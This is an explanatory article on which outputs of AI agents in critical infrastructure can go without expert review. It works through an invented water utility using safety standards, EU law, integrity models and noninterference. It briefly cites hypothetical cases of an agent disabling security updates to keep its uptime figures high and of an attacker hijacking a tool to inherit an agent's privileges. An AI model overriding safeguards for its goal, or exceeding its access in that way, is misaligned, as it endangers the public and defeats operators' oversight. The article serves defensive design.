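# Limits of AI agents in critical operations: what can be delegated without expert review

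## Agents, critical operations and the rule on unreviewed output

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes several steps towards a goal, using tools, without a person directing each step. Operators of water works, power grids, hospitals and communications networks have begun to use agents to summarise records, schedule repairs, diagnose faults and sometimes change machine settings, which trained staff used to handle. The operators then have to decide which results a qualified person should review before they are used.

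Expert review means that a qualified person checks an agent's output and can reject it before it takes effect. Output that takes effect without this check is unreviewed, whether it is a sentence in a report or a command to a pump. Under a common rule, an agent's output may go unreviewed only if it cannot affect a critical system. A critical system serves a function whose failure or incorrect operation can cause death, injury, serious damage or the loss of an essential service, though sectors and legislators grade criticality more finely. Whether the rule gives any guidance depends on how people interpret "critical", "affect" and, above all, "cannot".

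### Agents, chatbots and controllers

The word "agent" has no agreed definition. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed its uses and found that researchers have applied it to different things since the 1970s. Leading developers still stress different properties. OpenAI writes of "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic of systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A program that calls a tool, a program that pursues an objective over many steps and a program that adapts its behaviour over time can all be called agents, though each needs a different test. Users are confused too. Shome and colleagues (2026), whom Lassiter and Bent cite, found that some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, a mistake that could be dangerous in a control room.

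A chatbot returns text, and a person reads it and decides what to do with it, which provides a check of sorts. An agent acts without that check. The US signals-intelligence agency, NSA (2026), made the same distinction when it announced joint guidance on agents, saying that generative AI "typically requires human validation", whereas developers design agents to operate autonomously. The guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, lists what a designer has to supply to turn a language model into an agent: information to work from, a measurable goal such as keeping a server's downtime low, permissions, tools through which to act, and metrics for judging the outcome. Some agents also create sub-agents for parts of the job.

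The contrast with fixed automation matters more in industry, because industry has automated its processes for decades. A water works, for example, adds chlorine to kill pathogens. A conventional controller compares the measured chlorine with a target and uses a formula to adjust the speed of the dosing pump. An engineer can read the formula, and the same measurement always produces the same response. A chatbot could explain to the engineer why chlorine has been drifting downwards since Tuesday. An agent with the goal of keeping chlorine within range at the lowest cost might look up the trend, compare it with laboratory results, conclude that a sensor is dirty, order a cleaning and raise the target until the technician arrives. The agent chooses these steps itself, and it may choose differently next time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that identical prompts can lead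 to different actions, because of randomness in the model and changes in its context. Companies buy agents for their freedom to choose steps, but that freedom also makes their behaviour hard to certify.

### The layers of an industrial site

Operational technology is the set of computers and controllers that run physical processes. The fullest official treatment of AI in this setting is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies. Its definition of operational technology includes building management, fire control and door-locking systems as well as industrial control systems.

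To describe a site, the agencies use the Purdue model, a widely accepted scheme of layers. An invented water utility, which supplies 200,000 people from a river, has all of them:

- Field devices (level 0) touch the process itself. At the utility they include chlorine sensors, valves and the motors of the pumps.
- Controllers (level 1) regulate one piece of the process automatically. A small industrial computer reads the chlorine sensor and sets the dosing pump.
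- Supervision (levels 2 and 3) lets people watch and steer. Operators in the control room see readings and alarms on their screens and change targets there. At site level, a database of past readings, which engineers call a historian, supports planning.
- The business network (levels 4 and 5) holds email, billing, purchasing and work orders.

Most of these layers already use AI, but rarely the same kind. According to CISA and its partners, some modern controllers run small, pre-trained predictive models that detect anomalies or balance loads. Models at the supervisory levels detect early signs of equipment faults and forecast maintenance. Language models and agents typically work in the business network, possibly on data that operators have exported from the lower layers. The agencies describe this as typical practice and don't claim that the layers enforce it. They also tell operators to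 expect devices with AI capabilities for "engineering and modifying control", which would put newer kinds of AI much closer to physical equipment such as valves.

### Five degrees of authority

Knowing the layer at which an agent works is only half of what a manager needs. The other half is what the agent may do with its result, its degree of authority:

- Read: the agent collects and condenses information and files the result. It recommends nothing.
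- Advise: the agent ranks, forecasts or recommends. A person decides and acts.
- Propose: the agent prepares a specific action, ready to run, and the action waits for a person's approval.
- Act unless vetoed: the agent announces an action and carries it out after a set time unless a person stops it.
- Act and report: the agent carries out the action and informs a person afterwards.

The list above derives from work on underwater robots. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people and computers could share the remote control of undersea vehicles. It set out a ten-step scale between manual and automated control, at a time when many engineers thought of a system as one or the other. In its usual wording, the scale runs from a person who does everything to a computer that acts and ignores the person. Three of the middle steps appear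 almost unchanged in the list: the computer acts if the person approves, the computer gives the person a limited time to veto, and the computer acts and then informs the person.

A single scale of automation for a whole system proved too coarse, so Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished four kinds of function that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Designers can set the level of automation for each function separately. An agent that sorts alarms by urgency, for example, automates nearly all of the analysis and none of the action, which a single number would not show. Parasuraman and colleagues asked designers to choose levels by considering first how automation affects the performance of the people who work with it, and then its reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. Disputes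 about agents still concern much the same issues 26 years later.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) presents a more recent scale, which defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The paper illustrates each level with the same agent, tools and request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI. An operator does the planning while the agent suggests search terms. A collaborator edits the agent's plan and takes over some of the work. A consultant comments on the plan and the drafts, which the agent then revises. An approver supplies a password when the agent meets a login page and confirms the format of the report. An observer receives the finished report, and until then can only read the activity log or press an emergency off-switch.

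The software stays the same throughout, so the example supports the main claim of *Levels of Autonomy*, that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. Even a very capable agent can be designed to ask before every step. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting an organisation's in-house agents by risk, adopts the paper's five levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones.

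The scale has some gaps when applied to critical operations. Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI agent, so an "approver" need not be a person, let alone a qualified one. The scale also has no level for a veto, such as the common industrial arrangement in which an operator has ten minutes to cancel a particular command. This falls between the approver, who must say yes before a consequential action, and the observer, who can only shut everything down. Their proposed test of autonomy runs an agent on tasks with as little help as possible and assigns the level at which the agent first reaches a set success rate. This measures how much help an agent needs, not how much freedom it should have, and their own argument for separating autonomy from capability is a good reason to keep the two apart.

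Engineers and regulators often summarize all this by saying whether a person is in, on or out of the loop. A person is in the loop if nothing happens until that person decides, as with "propose". A person on the loop watches the agent act and can stop it, as with "act unless vetoed". A person out of the loop learns of an action afterwards, as with "act and report", or never learns of it.

Being in the loop is still weaker than expert review. An operator who works through a ranked list of alarms is in the loop because they make every decision. But the ranking influences those decisions as soon as it appears on the screen, and if nobody compares it with the raw alarms, it is an unreviewed output. The veto has a related weakness. Because silence counts as consent, the log looks the same whether an expert examined and accepted an action or nobody looked at it.

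### The rule in official guidance

Two sets of joint guidance come close to the rule. The stricter one covers agents, and the Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The NSA dates its release to April 30, 2026, and the guidance became current in May. The agencies want organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

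A person must approve any high-impact action before the agent takes it. The agencies' examples are system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records. A request to delete logs should be quarantined until a person has reviewed it. Designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. People should be able to watch and interrupt the agent while it works, and to reverse its actions afterwards.

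The agencies leave each organisation to decide which actions are low-risk by classifying them according to potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. For actions with "moderate stakes", they suggest approval by several agents, and they add a human approver only when the stakes are high. An organisation following this advice could let agents approve each other's moderately risky actions, which is hard to reconcile with restricting agents to low-risk tasks. The agencies also recommend deploying agents incrementally, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks", and extending their autonomy as evaluations allow, so the restriction looks more like a starting point than a permanent limit.

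The principles for operational technology (OT) of December 3, 2025 are less strict. CISA and its partners advise operators to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop", which allows some such control. Where AI already updates control logic, they recommend safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors and points at which a person can intervene. Where AI only makes recommendations, engineers can feed these into the site's existing procedure for approving changes. Their firmest statement is that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT. They state that all the principles are voluntary.

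The two also set limits by different criteria. The guidance on agents sorts tasks by risk, wherever in the organisation the agent works. The principles for operational technology depend mainly on whether the AI actively controls equipment. Suppose the water utility wants an agent to decide when its pumps run. Under the guidance on agents, the utility would first have to argue that pumping is a low-risk task, and it would probably fail. Under the principles for operational technology, it could proceed cautiously, with thresholds and a way for operators to intervene. An agent that answers customers' letters falls outside the principles, but the guidance on agents may well rule it out if the letters contain personal data.

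Subject matter is probably a better explanation than disagreement between institutions, which is unlikely because six agencies signed both documents. The older principles also cover predictive models and refer to AI techniques that engineers have used in critical infrastructure for many years. The newer guidance is mainly about agents built on language models and refers readers with industrial equipment back to the principles.

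The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners open their guidance on agents by reporting that agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors" and support mission-critical capabilities. Their own advice would mostly rule this out. The agencies give no numbers, name no operator and describe only hypothetical incidents, so the extent of the practice is unclear. Much of it may be office work on the business network, where CISA and its partners locate most agents, though "mission-critical" suggests that not all of it is. Either way, the rule is not a reliable description of what operators currently do.

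### The argument for the rule

The agencies mostly list risks and countermeasures, and leave the reasoning between them implicit. Written out, the case for the rule needs four premises:

1. Agents err, and nobody can show that they err rarely enough to meet the standard of a critical function.
2. Expert review removes enough of the errors.
3. An error in a critical function costs more than the review.
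4. For some outputs, an organisation can show that no path leads to a critical function. A path is any chain of commands, data, credentials, advice or omissions by which an output can change such a function.

A little arithmetic shows how they fit together. Let *p* be the probability that an output contains a harmful error, *d* the share of such errors that an expert catches, *L* the loss from an error that gets through, and *c* the cost of one review, including the delay. Review is worth its cost when

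*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose an agent at a water utility changes the chlorine target. The figures in this example are invented. One change in 1,000 is harmful and costs $2 million, and an expert review costs $20 and catches 80% of harmful changes. Each review then prevents an expected loss of $1,600, so the utility should pay for it. Now suppose the agent summarizes the shift log, and one summary in 50 contains an error, which costs $100. If the expert again catches 80% of errors, a $20 review prevents an expected loss of only $1.60, so the utility should use the summaries without review.

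The loss is only $100 because of the premise about paths. If a wrong summary leads the night shift to believe that a closed valve is open, the loss falls on the water supply and may run into the millions. The calculation then favours expert review, even though the agent is no worse at summarising. If no output could pass this test, the rule would still be true, but every output would need expert review.

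The rule depends just as much on the premise about review. If experts catch few of the errors that matter, *d* falls towards zero and the organisation pays for sign-offs that provide little protection. It would then be sensible to keep agents out of critical functions altogether, which is a stricter rule than the one discussed here. The premise about errors concerns proof of reliability. A better model might be reliable enough tomorrow, but the rule would still require review until somebody could demonstrate it.

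The official statements that support the premise about errors are plausible, but none comes with an error rate. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that language models "quite often make mistakes" and that the limits of today's evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to reliably validate agents' security. CISA and its partners write that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently.

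The agencies confidently recommend human approval but concede that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. Feng and colleagues add that disengaged approvers may approve actions without checking them carefully, and that a user who does not understand very complex information may introduce errors the agent would have avoided alone. The cost premise is the least contested of the four, at least when a review takes minutes and the process can wait.

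The strongest challenge to the separation that the fourth premise requires comes from the rule's own supporters. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's hypothetical incidents, an organisation lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it wide access to finance, email and contracts. Other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, which would have seemed harmless if assessed by itself. The attacker inherits the agent's privileges and approves payments without setting off an alert.

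### Six tasks at an invented water utility

The fictional utility wants to apply the rule to a single agent with six tasks. Its managers have given the agent more authority for some tasks than for others, partly by design and partly because the supplier delivered it that way.

| Task | What the agent produces | Degree of authority | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift-log summaries | One page for the incoming shift, drawn from the outgoing operators' notes | Read | Supervision |
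| Customer messages | Replies to questions and notices of interruptions, which go out at once | Act and report | Business network |
| Maintenance scheduling | A weekly list of work orders for pumps, valves and sensors | Propose; the maintenance planner approves | Business network, with data from the historian |
| Alarm ranking | The order in which alarms appear on the control-room screen | Advise | Supervision |
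| Pump scheduling | Start and stop times that follow reservoir levels and electricity prices | Act unless vetoed within 15 minutes | Supervision |
| Chlorine dosing | A new target for the dosing controller | Propose; the duty operator approves | Supervision, with effect on the controller |

Part of this table is easy to sort. Chlorine dosing needs an expert, because too little chlorine leaves pathogens in the water and too much is also hazardous. Pump scheduling probably needs one too, and a 15-minute wait that may pass without a response might not count as review. Customer messages can also affect someone's health, such as when the agent tells a customer whether the water is safe for a baby's bottle, even though messages and summaries look like office work.

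Maintenance scheduling is harder to classify. CISA and its partners describe a fictional company that uses AI to predict when an industrial generator will fail. The only risk they list for this use is that the company might replace equipment too early. They do not list the opposite error, in which the AI predicts that a machine is fine when it is about to break. At the utility, that machine could be the only standby pump for the dosing line. The agent would have left a necessary work order off the list, and the planner would have approved the list because everything on it was correct.

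## What makes a function critical

How critical a function is depends on the harm its failure causes, so ordinary office work, such as the utility's missing work order, can be as critical as more dramatic work.

Work can be difficult, urgent, valuable or secret without being critical. Finding the cheapest pumping schedule for a week of changing electricity prices takes hard mathematics. Anyone can type a new chlorine target into the controller, but the wrong number can make people ill. A journalist who asks about rising bills wants an answer within the hour, but the water supply doesn't depend on it. It does depend on the standby pump, which a technician can inspect on any day this quarter. A badly negotiated electricity contract may cost the utility more than a burst main, but it doesn't interrupt anyone's water. Customers' bank details need strict protection, but that mostly means limiting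 what the agent can read, and an engineer's review of its output would add little.

Criticality is also narrower than risk. The EU's AI Act, reproduced with its latest changes in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A criticality grade should leave out the probability that the agent errs. Otherwise, a manager who believes the agent rarely errs could grade chlorine dosing as harmless, then cite that grade as a reason not to check whether it does.

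### How engineers grade functions

Engineers in process industries such as chemicals and water treatment rely on IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, and standards derived from it. They apply these standards to safety functions such as the utility's trip, a simple device that stops the dosing pump when chlorine rises above a fixed limit. Engineers assign each function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, which sets how often it may fail. The bands below come from *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), a set of slides from the 61508 Association, and from the instrument maker PR electronics.

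| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour, continuous operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

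A trip sits idle until something goes wrong, so engineers count how often it fails when it is needed. According to Pepperl+Fuchs, another manufacturer, a level 1 trip may fail dangerously at most once in every ten demands. Other safety functions operate continuously, so engineers count their dangerous failures per hour. For these functions, level 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in about 11 years, and level 4 allows at most one in about 11,000 years.

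A hazard analysis determines the level. Suppose the utility's dosing controller fails and overdoses once in ten years, and the utility will accept an overdose reaching customers once in 5,000 years. (These figures are invented, as are all later ones about the utility.) The trip must then miss no more than one overdose in 500, which requires level 2. If the utility adds a second, separate analyser that closes the outlet to the town and fails one time in ten, the trip can miss one overdose in 50, and level 1 is enough.

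A safety integrity level measures how much protection a particular function still has to supply, so a level-1 function may guard against a mild harm, or against a terrible one that other equipment also guards against. The kind of harm matters too. The part of the process-industry standard IEC 61511 published as IEC (2016) has separate methods for environmental damage and for loss of assets.

An agent that is right 95 times in 100 fails less often than the Level 1 limit of one time in ten, but this alone does not show that it reaches Level 1. The equipment maker ABB warns that showing a level takes "far more than a quantitative exercise". The evidence must also cover the hazard analysis, the requirements and the design, and the failure rate is itself hard to prove.

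Aviation grades software more directly by the harm its failure could cause. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, developers assign level A to software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe, usually the loss of the aircraft with many deaths. Level B covers hazardous failures, which may seriously injure or kill a few people on board. Level C covers major failures, such as those that greatly increase the crew's workload. Level D covers minor failures, and level E covers failures that have no effect on safety. The level determines how many objectives the developer must produce evidence for, from 71 at level A to 26 at level D and none at level E. The standard does not assign failure probabilities to the levels, because software does not wear out at random and a design error causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur.

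Nuclear engineers classify a function by its role in preventing an accident. Under IEC 61226, functions with a principal role, such as automatic reactor shutdown, belong to category A. Category B functions complement them, and category C functions have an auxiliary or indirect role. This classification suits agents fairly well because most of what they produce in a plant is auxiliary, and the standard still treats auxiliary functions as relevant to safety.

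### What EU law counts as critical

Under Annex III of the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The reason given in *Recital 55* is that failures may endanger life and health "at large scale" and appreciably disrupt social and economic life. According to the European Parliament, the duties for these systems will apply from December 2, 2027.

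Under European Union law, a safety component is one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added in July 2026 that a safety function must have the intended purpose of preventing or mitigating such risks. Its recitals exclude systems meant solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation.

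A system can still qualify as high-risk solely because of what could happen if it fails. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that this includes systems that seem at first to have nothing to do with safety. For example, the utility's pump scheduling exists to save electricity, which suggests it is not high-risk, but its failure could empty a reservoir.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify most such cases by purpose. To count as high-risk under the critical infrastructure entry, a system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. Systems used for support, information or optimisation do not qualify. A member state must also have formally designated the operator as critical. Without that designation, the entry does not cover the hypothetical utility, even though 200,000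 customers depend on it for water.

Read literally, the draft does not cover even chlorine dosing, because dosing protects the people who drink the water, not the pipes. *Recital 55* mentions the health and safety of persons alongside physical integrity, so dosing probably qualifies, but a careful utility would want the final text to confirm this. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt that text by the end of 2026.

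The examples in the draft are hard to reconcile. The European Commission includes a system that detects overweight objects on weak bridges, although bridge managers can do without it, but excludes a traffic-flow platform partly because "traffic systems can function without it". It excludes robots that patrol heating plants because they can only detect problems, yet the draft's own list of safety functions includes detecting dangerous situations. It includes a real-time translation tool for transport staff because drivers and control centres have to understand each other. An operator would struggle to predict from these cases how a new kind of agent would be classified. Exclusion also doesn't imply that a system is harmless. The Commission excludes AI safety components in nuclear energy production because other EU law governs nuclear safety.

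The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, defines a function as "critical or important" if its disruption would materially impair the firm's financial performance or the soundness or continuity of its services. A function also qualifies if its failure would materially impair the firm's compliance with its authorisation or with financial services law. A function can therefore be critical under DORA even if its failure would hurt nobody, either because of its commercial value, which an engineer would set aside, or because it handles legal reporting.

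DORA's approach is in one respect the better model for deciding what an agent may do without review, because it judges a function by what happens when it fails, regardless of what the supplier intended the software to do. But its list of harms is too broad for a water utility, where almost every department could claim to affect financial performance.

### The six tasks, graded

The utility can grade its own tasks by assuming that the agent's output is wrong and that no safeguard intervenes. The grade is high if the error would cause death, injury, serious damage or loss of supply, either in ordinary conditions or in the emergency that the function exists to handle. It is medium if that harm would also require a coincidence, such as the failure of another machine. It is low if the error would cause only cost or inconvenience.

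| Task | Worst credible result | Grade | Likely status under the Commission's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine dosing | Customers drink untreated or overdosed water | High | Probably high-risk |
| Pump scheduling | A reservoir runs empty | High | Probably excluded as optimisation |
| Alarm ranking | Operators overlook a dosing failure | High | Unclear |
| Customer messages | A parent uses contaminated water for a baby's bottle | High for water quality, low for bills | Probably excluded as information |
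| Maintenance scheduling | The standby dosing pump fails unnoticed | Medium | Unclear |
| Shift-log summaries | The night shift relies on a closed valve during a fire | Medium | Probably excluded as information |

No task is rated low on every measure. The customer messages are the most awkward case because they have a high grade and the agent has more authority over them than over any other task. The utility could split the task and exempt only the billing questions from review.

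It is unclear whether alarm ranking is high-risk, because the European Commission classifies similar systems differently. It treats anomaly detection as high-risk when it supports decisions about a power grid's load, stability or shutdown, but not when an operator checks the results. Yet the Commission also writes that human involvement cannot by itself change a system's class. The classification of maintenance tools is similarly unclear. Under the draft, detecting a need for maintenance is a safety function if skipping the work may directly lead to harm, but a maintenance tool for gas pipelines is excluded because separate safety systems keep running.

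Splitting the agent into six modules would not necessarily help its supplier, because the Commission would assess linked components, including agents, together when they jointly serve a high-risk purpose. It would exempt only genuinely separable parts.

### Grades that change with conditions

The medium grade for maintenance depends on having a spare chlorine dosing pump. In a drought, the river runs low and warm and the water needs more chlorine than one pump can deliver, so both pumps have to run and there is no spare. If the agent left the standby pump's overhaul off the list in March, the utility discovers the omission in August, when it needs that pump.

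The grade should therefore reflect the worst conditions that the utility can foresee while the output still has effects. A shift summary matters for perhaps twelve hours, so its grade can change with the weather. A decision in March to skip an overhaul has effects for months, so it has to be graded as if it were made in August.

European classification handles this poorly. The Commission sensibly wants assessors to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm, but the provider classifies the system before putting it on the market and cannot know when the backup will be in use. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) take a more flexible approach in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, a paper on AI and robots in critical infrastructure. They put a person on the loop for predictive maintenance if operation is stable, and they expect operators to switch between modes of oversight as conditions change.

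A demand forecast raises a different difficulty, because it has an effect only when somebody uses it to decide which power stations will run the next day. The European Commission excludes demand forecasts because the core safety functions are handled separately. It concedes that a faulty forecast of grid imbalance could mislead the market, affect grid stability and disrupt supply, but it excludes these forecasts too because they have no direct link to the harm.

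Suppose an agent forecasts that tomorrow's electricity demand will peak at 38 gigawatts, and the true figure is 40. If the grid operator holds 3 gigawatts in reserve, the mistake costs money but the lights stay on. If the agent also sets the reserve, and cuts it to 1 gigawatt because it expects mild weather, the grid is a gigawatt short. The forecast deserves a medium grade in the first case and a high one in the second. Its link to an outage is no more direct in the second case, but the safeguard now depends on the same mistaken belief about the weather.

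### Whether a long causal chain makes everything critical

Sceptics can object that this reasoning has no clear limit. For example, if an agent in the accounts department pays the chlorine supplier late, the supplier could suspend deliveries, the tank could run dry, and untreated water could reach the town. If a similar chain can link every output to a critical function, the grades no longer distinguish between outputs.

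Research on infrastructure gives the objection some support. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that small disruptions can spread through linked systems and grow into outages, and that failures involving electricity or communications often spread far beyond where they began. The Commission's answer, to consider only "direct" effects, is weak because an effect ten steps removed from its cause can still be almost certain.

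Engineers have a better method, called layers of protection analysis. They take one initiating fault and one harm, estimate how often the fault occurs, multiply by the probability that each barrier in between fails, and compare the result with the frequency of harm that the organisation will tolerate. In a worked example from ABB, the fault is the failure of a steam control loop and the harm is a fire from a ruptured distillation column. Multiplying by factors of 0.1 and by the relief valve's probability of failure gives a likelihood of one in a million. Adding a safety function that fails once in 100 demands lowers it to one in 100 million. A barrier counts only if it can stop the harm by itself, works independently of the fault and the other barriers, and can be tested.

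The length of the chain does not enter the calculation. At the utility, assume that the agent gets every monthly invoice wrong. A purchasing clerk overlooks the supplier's warning one time in ten. The stock alarm, backed by a month's reserve and a second supplier, fails one time in 100. A trip that closes the outlet when chlorine is too low also fails one time in 100. Untreated water then reaches customers

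12 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00012 times a year,

or about once in 8,300 years, which is rarer than the once in 5,000 years that the utility accepts. (The closed outlet would itself interrupt the supply, which is a different harm and needs its own calculation.)

If the agent proposes a dangerous chlorine target every week, the duty operator approves one in five, and the high-chlorine trip fails one time in 100, an overdose gets through 52 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.104 times a year, or about once in ten years. This estimate is optimistic because there would be about ten demands on the trip a year, and the bands for failure on demand assume no more than one a year.

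Chlorination is equally critical in both examples. Because of the barriers, the accounts agent is tolerable even if it is always wrong, but someone would have to prove that the dosing agent is usually right before accepting it. In practice, "cannot affect" can therefore mean that the remaining barriers keep the harm below the accepted frequency however badly the agent performs.

### Where the barriers fail together

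The multiplication is valid only if the barriers are independent, and agents can easily make them dependent. For example, the accounts agent may also answer the supplier's emails and monitor the chlorine stock. If one wrong entry in its records shows that the supplier has been paid and the delivery has arrived, both the clerk and the stock alarm will fail to catch the problem. Only the trip remains, and the estimated frequency of failure rises from once in 8,300 years to about once in eight years.

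Engineers have long known about such common-cause failures. IEC 61508 represents them with a factor β, the share of a component's failures that strike its twin at the same time, and an early draft of its sixth part, IEC (1997), already had tables for estimating it. If each of two identical sensors fails with probability *p*, both fail with a probability of roughly

β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

With *p* at 0.01 and no common cause, both sensors fail one time in 10,000. A β of 5% raises that to about six times in 10,000. The tables of β values are for hardware, so nobody can look up β for two agents built on the same language model, or for an agent and an operator who has learned to trust its summaries.

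Another limit is that the analysis covers only the chains of events that the team thinks of, and Sharma and Pursiainen note that in some crises people understand cause and effect only afterwards. The analysis also treats failures as chance events, while an attacker deliberately looks for the combination of failures that defeats every barrier. For both reasons, a result of once in 8,300 years is best treated as acceptable only if the team has missed nothing.

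Even a sound analysis of one site can mislead a company that owns many. Suppose a single agent schedules maintenance at forty plants. Each month, at each plant, there is one chance in 100 that the agent omits an overhaul and leaves the plant without a working standby pump, and one chance in 100 that the main pump fails. A plant loses its dosing when both happen. If the omissions are independent, two or more plants lose their dosing in the same month about once in 10,700 years.

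If the agent misreads one manufacturer's bulletin and makes the same omission at every plant, all forty are without a standby at once. The average number of failures stays the same, but two or more plants fail in the same month about once in 137 years, nearly 80 times as often. A company with one emergency crew and one set of spare parts can rescue one plant but may be able to do little for a second.

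Each of the forty site managers could correctly rate the agent's scheduling as medium criticality for their own plant. The company should rate it as high, because the same agent schedules every plant and one mistake could affect many of them at once.

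## How an output can reach a critical system

The estimate for the late chlorine payment was possible only because someone had written down how an unpaid invoice could lead to untreated water. Most such routes are never written down, but the rule's fourth premise requires an organisation to show that, for some outputs, no route to a critical function exists. Managers tend to infer this from the name of the task, since a summary sounds harmless. It is safer to check for a route, whatever the task is called.

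### Six kinds of path

At the invented water utility, an output can travel in six ways:

- Command: the agent sets a value or starts a machine. It raises the chlorine target.
- Data: the agent writes something that a program later reads. It marks a level sensor's readings as faulty, and the pump-scheduling software ignores a reservoir that is emptying.
- Credential: the agent holds, or can find, a password or key that opens more than its task needs. The account with which it reads work orders can also change controller settings.
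- Advice: a person acts on what the agent wrote. The night shift believes that a closed valve is open.
- Shared resource: the agent and a critical function depend on the same equipment. The agent's queries overload the historian, and the trend displays in the control room freeze.
- Omission or delay: something that people expected from the agent doesn't arrive. The standby pump's overhaul is missing from the weekly list.

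Engineers find commands easily because they designed the connections that carry them. A shared resource is easier to miss because an output can be flawless and still strain it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a small flaw that makes a group of agents keep replanning and handing tasks to each other until the system runs short of resources. An omission can even look like success. In another of the agencies' examples, an agent meant to maximise uptime disables security updates because they require reboots, which would keep its uptime figures high.

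### Levels of trust

Computer scientists studied a version of this problem for the US Air Force in the 1970s. Most work on military computers then concerned secrecy, but Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) examined how a shared computer could keep its information valid. In Biba's sense, a system has integrity if people can trust it to follow a well-defined code of behaviour, though someone else has to decide beforehand whether that code is good.

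Biba compared direct threats to a knife attack and indirect threats to poisoned food. A program poses a direct threat if it overwrites a protected file, and an indirect one if it supplies bad data that a trusted program then uses. Guarding against direct threats only requires checking who is writing to what, but guarding against indirect threats requires knowing where each piece of information originally came from and how it travelled. This history is easily lost when a supervisor pastes an agent's summary into an email and a colleague copies a line of it into a planning spreadsheet.

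The best known of Biba's policies gives an integrity level to every subject, meaning a person or program that acts, and to every object, such as a file or a setting. Ray (2018), in lecture slides from Colorado State University, sets out its two rules. If *i* is the integrity level, a subject *s* may read an object *o* only if

*i*(*s*) ≤ *i*(*o*),

and may write to it only if

*i*(*o*) ≤ *i*(*s*).

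In Biba's integrity model, a subject may not read data less trusted than itself or alter data more trusted than itself. Suppose the utility puts the dosing controller at level 3, the historian and the pump-scheduling software at level 2, and the agent at level 1. The agent may read the historian but may not correct it, and the scheduling software may not read the agent's files. Biba assumed that somebody had verified a program before trusting it. Nobody can yet do that for an agent, so the utility gives it the lowest level.

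The policy would be far too strict if applied to people, because a duty operator at level 3 could not read anything the agent wrote. An organisation that wants any benefit from agents in critical work needs a controlled exception, and expert review can provide one. The agent's draft arrives at level 1, and an engineer compares it with the evidence and either rejects it or releases it at level 3.

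Review should raise the trust level of only the content that the engineer checked, so the maintenance planner's approval does not cover a work order that the agent left out.

### Proving that an agent has no influence

Levels restrict reading and writing, but an organisation ultimately cares about influence. In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced noninterference, a definition of the absence of influence. As Rushby explains in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (1992), one part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can influence what the second later sees.

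To make this precise, let α be a sequence of actions by everyone connected to the system. Let *a* be a further action by a part of the system called *v*, and let test(α, *a*) be the output that *v* receives when it performs *a* after α. Then purge(α, *v*) is the same sequence without the actions of those who must not influence *v*. The system is secure if, for every α and every *a*,

test(α, *a*) = test(purge(α, *v*), *a*).

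At the utility, *v* could be the dosing controller. An engineer takes a week's log, deletes everything the agent did and replays the rest. If the controller receives the same readings and targets both times, the agent did not interfere that week. A proof that the agent never interferes has to cover every possible week, including weeks when the agent does something new, so it requires no estimate of how often the agent errs. Even an agent that is always wrong would pass if the system around it were built correctly, which makes the proof useful when nobody can show how reliable the agent is.

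Engineers cannot test every possible sequence of actions, so Rushby's theorem replaces that task with conditions on single steps. If two states of the system look the same to the controller, it must receive the same output in both, and the states must still look the same to it after the same action is taken in each. No action by the agent may change what the controller observes.

Noninterference also deals with omissions better than rules on reading and writing do, since an agent that stays silent writes nothing. It compares what happens with the agent's actions to what happens without them. If a pump works only because the agent orders its overhauls, removing those orders changes whether the pump works.

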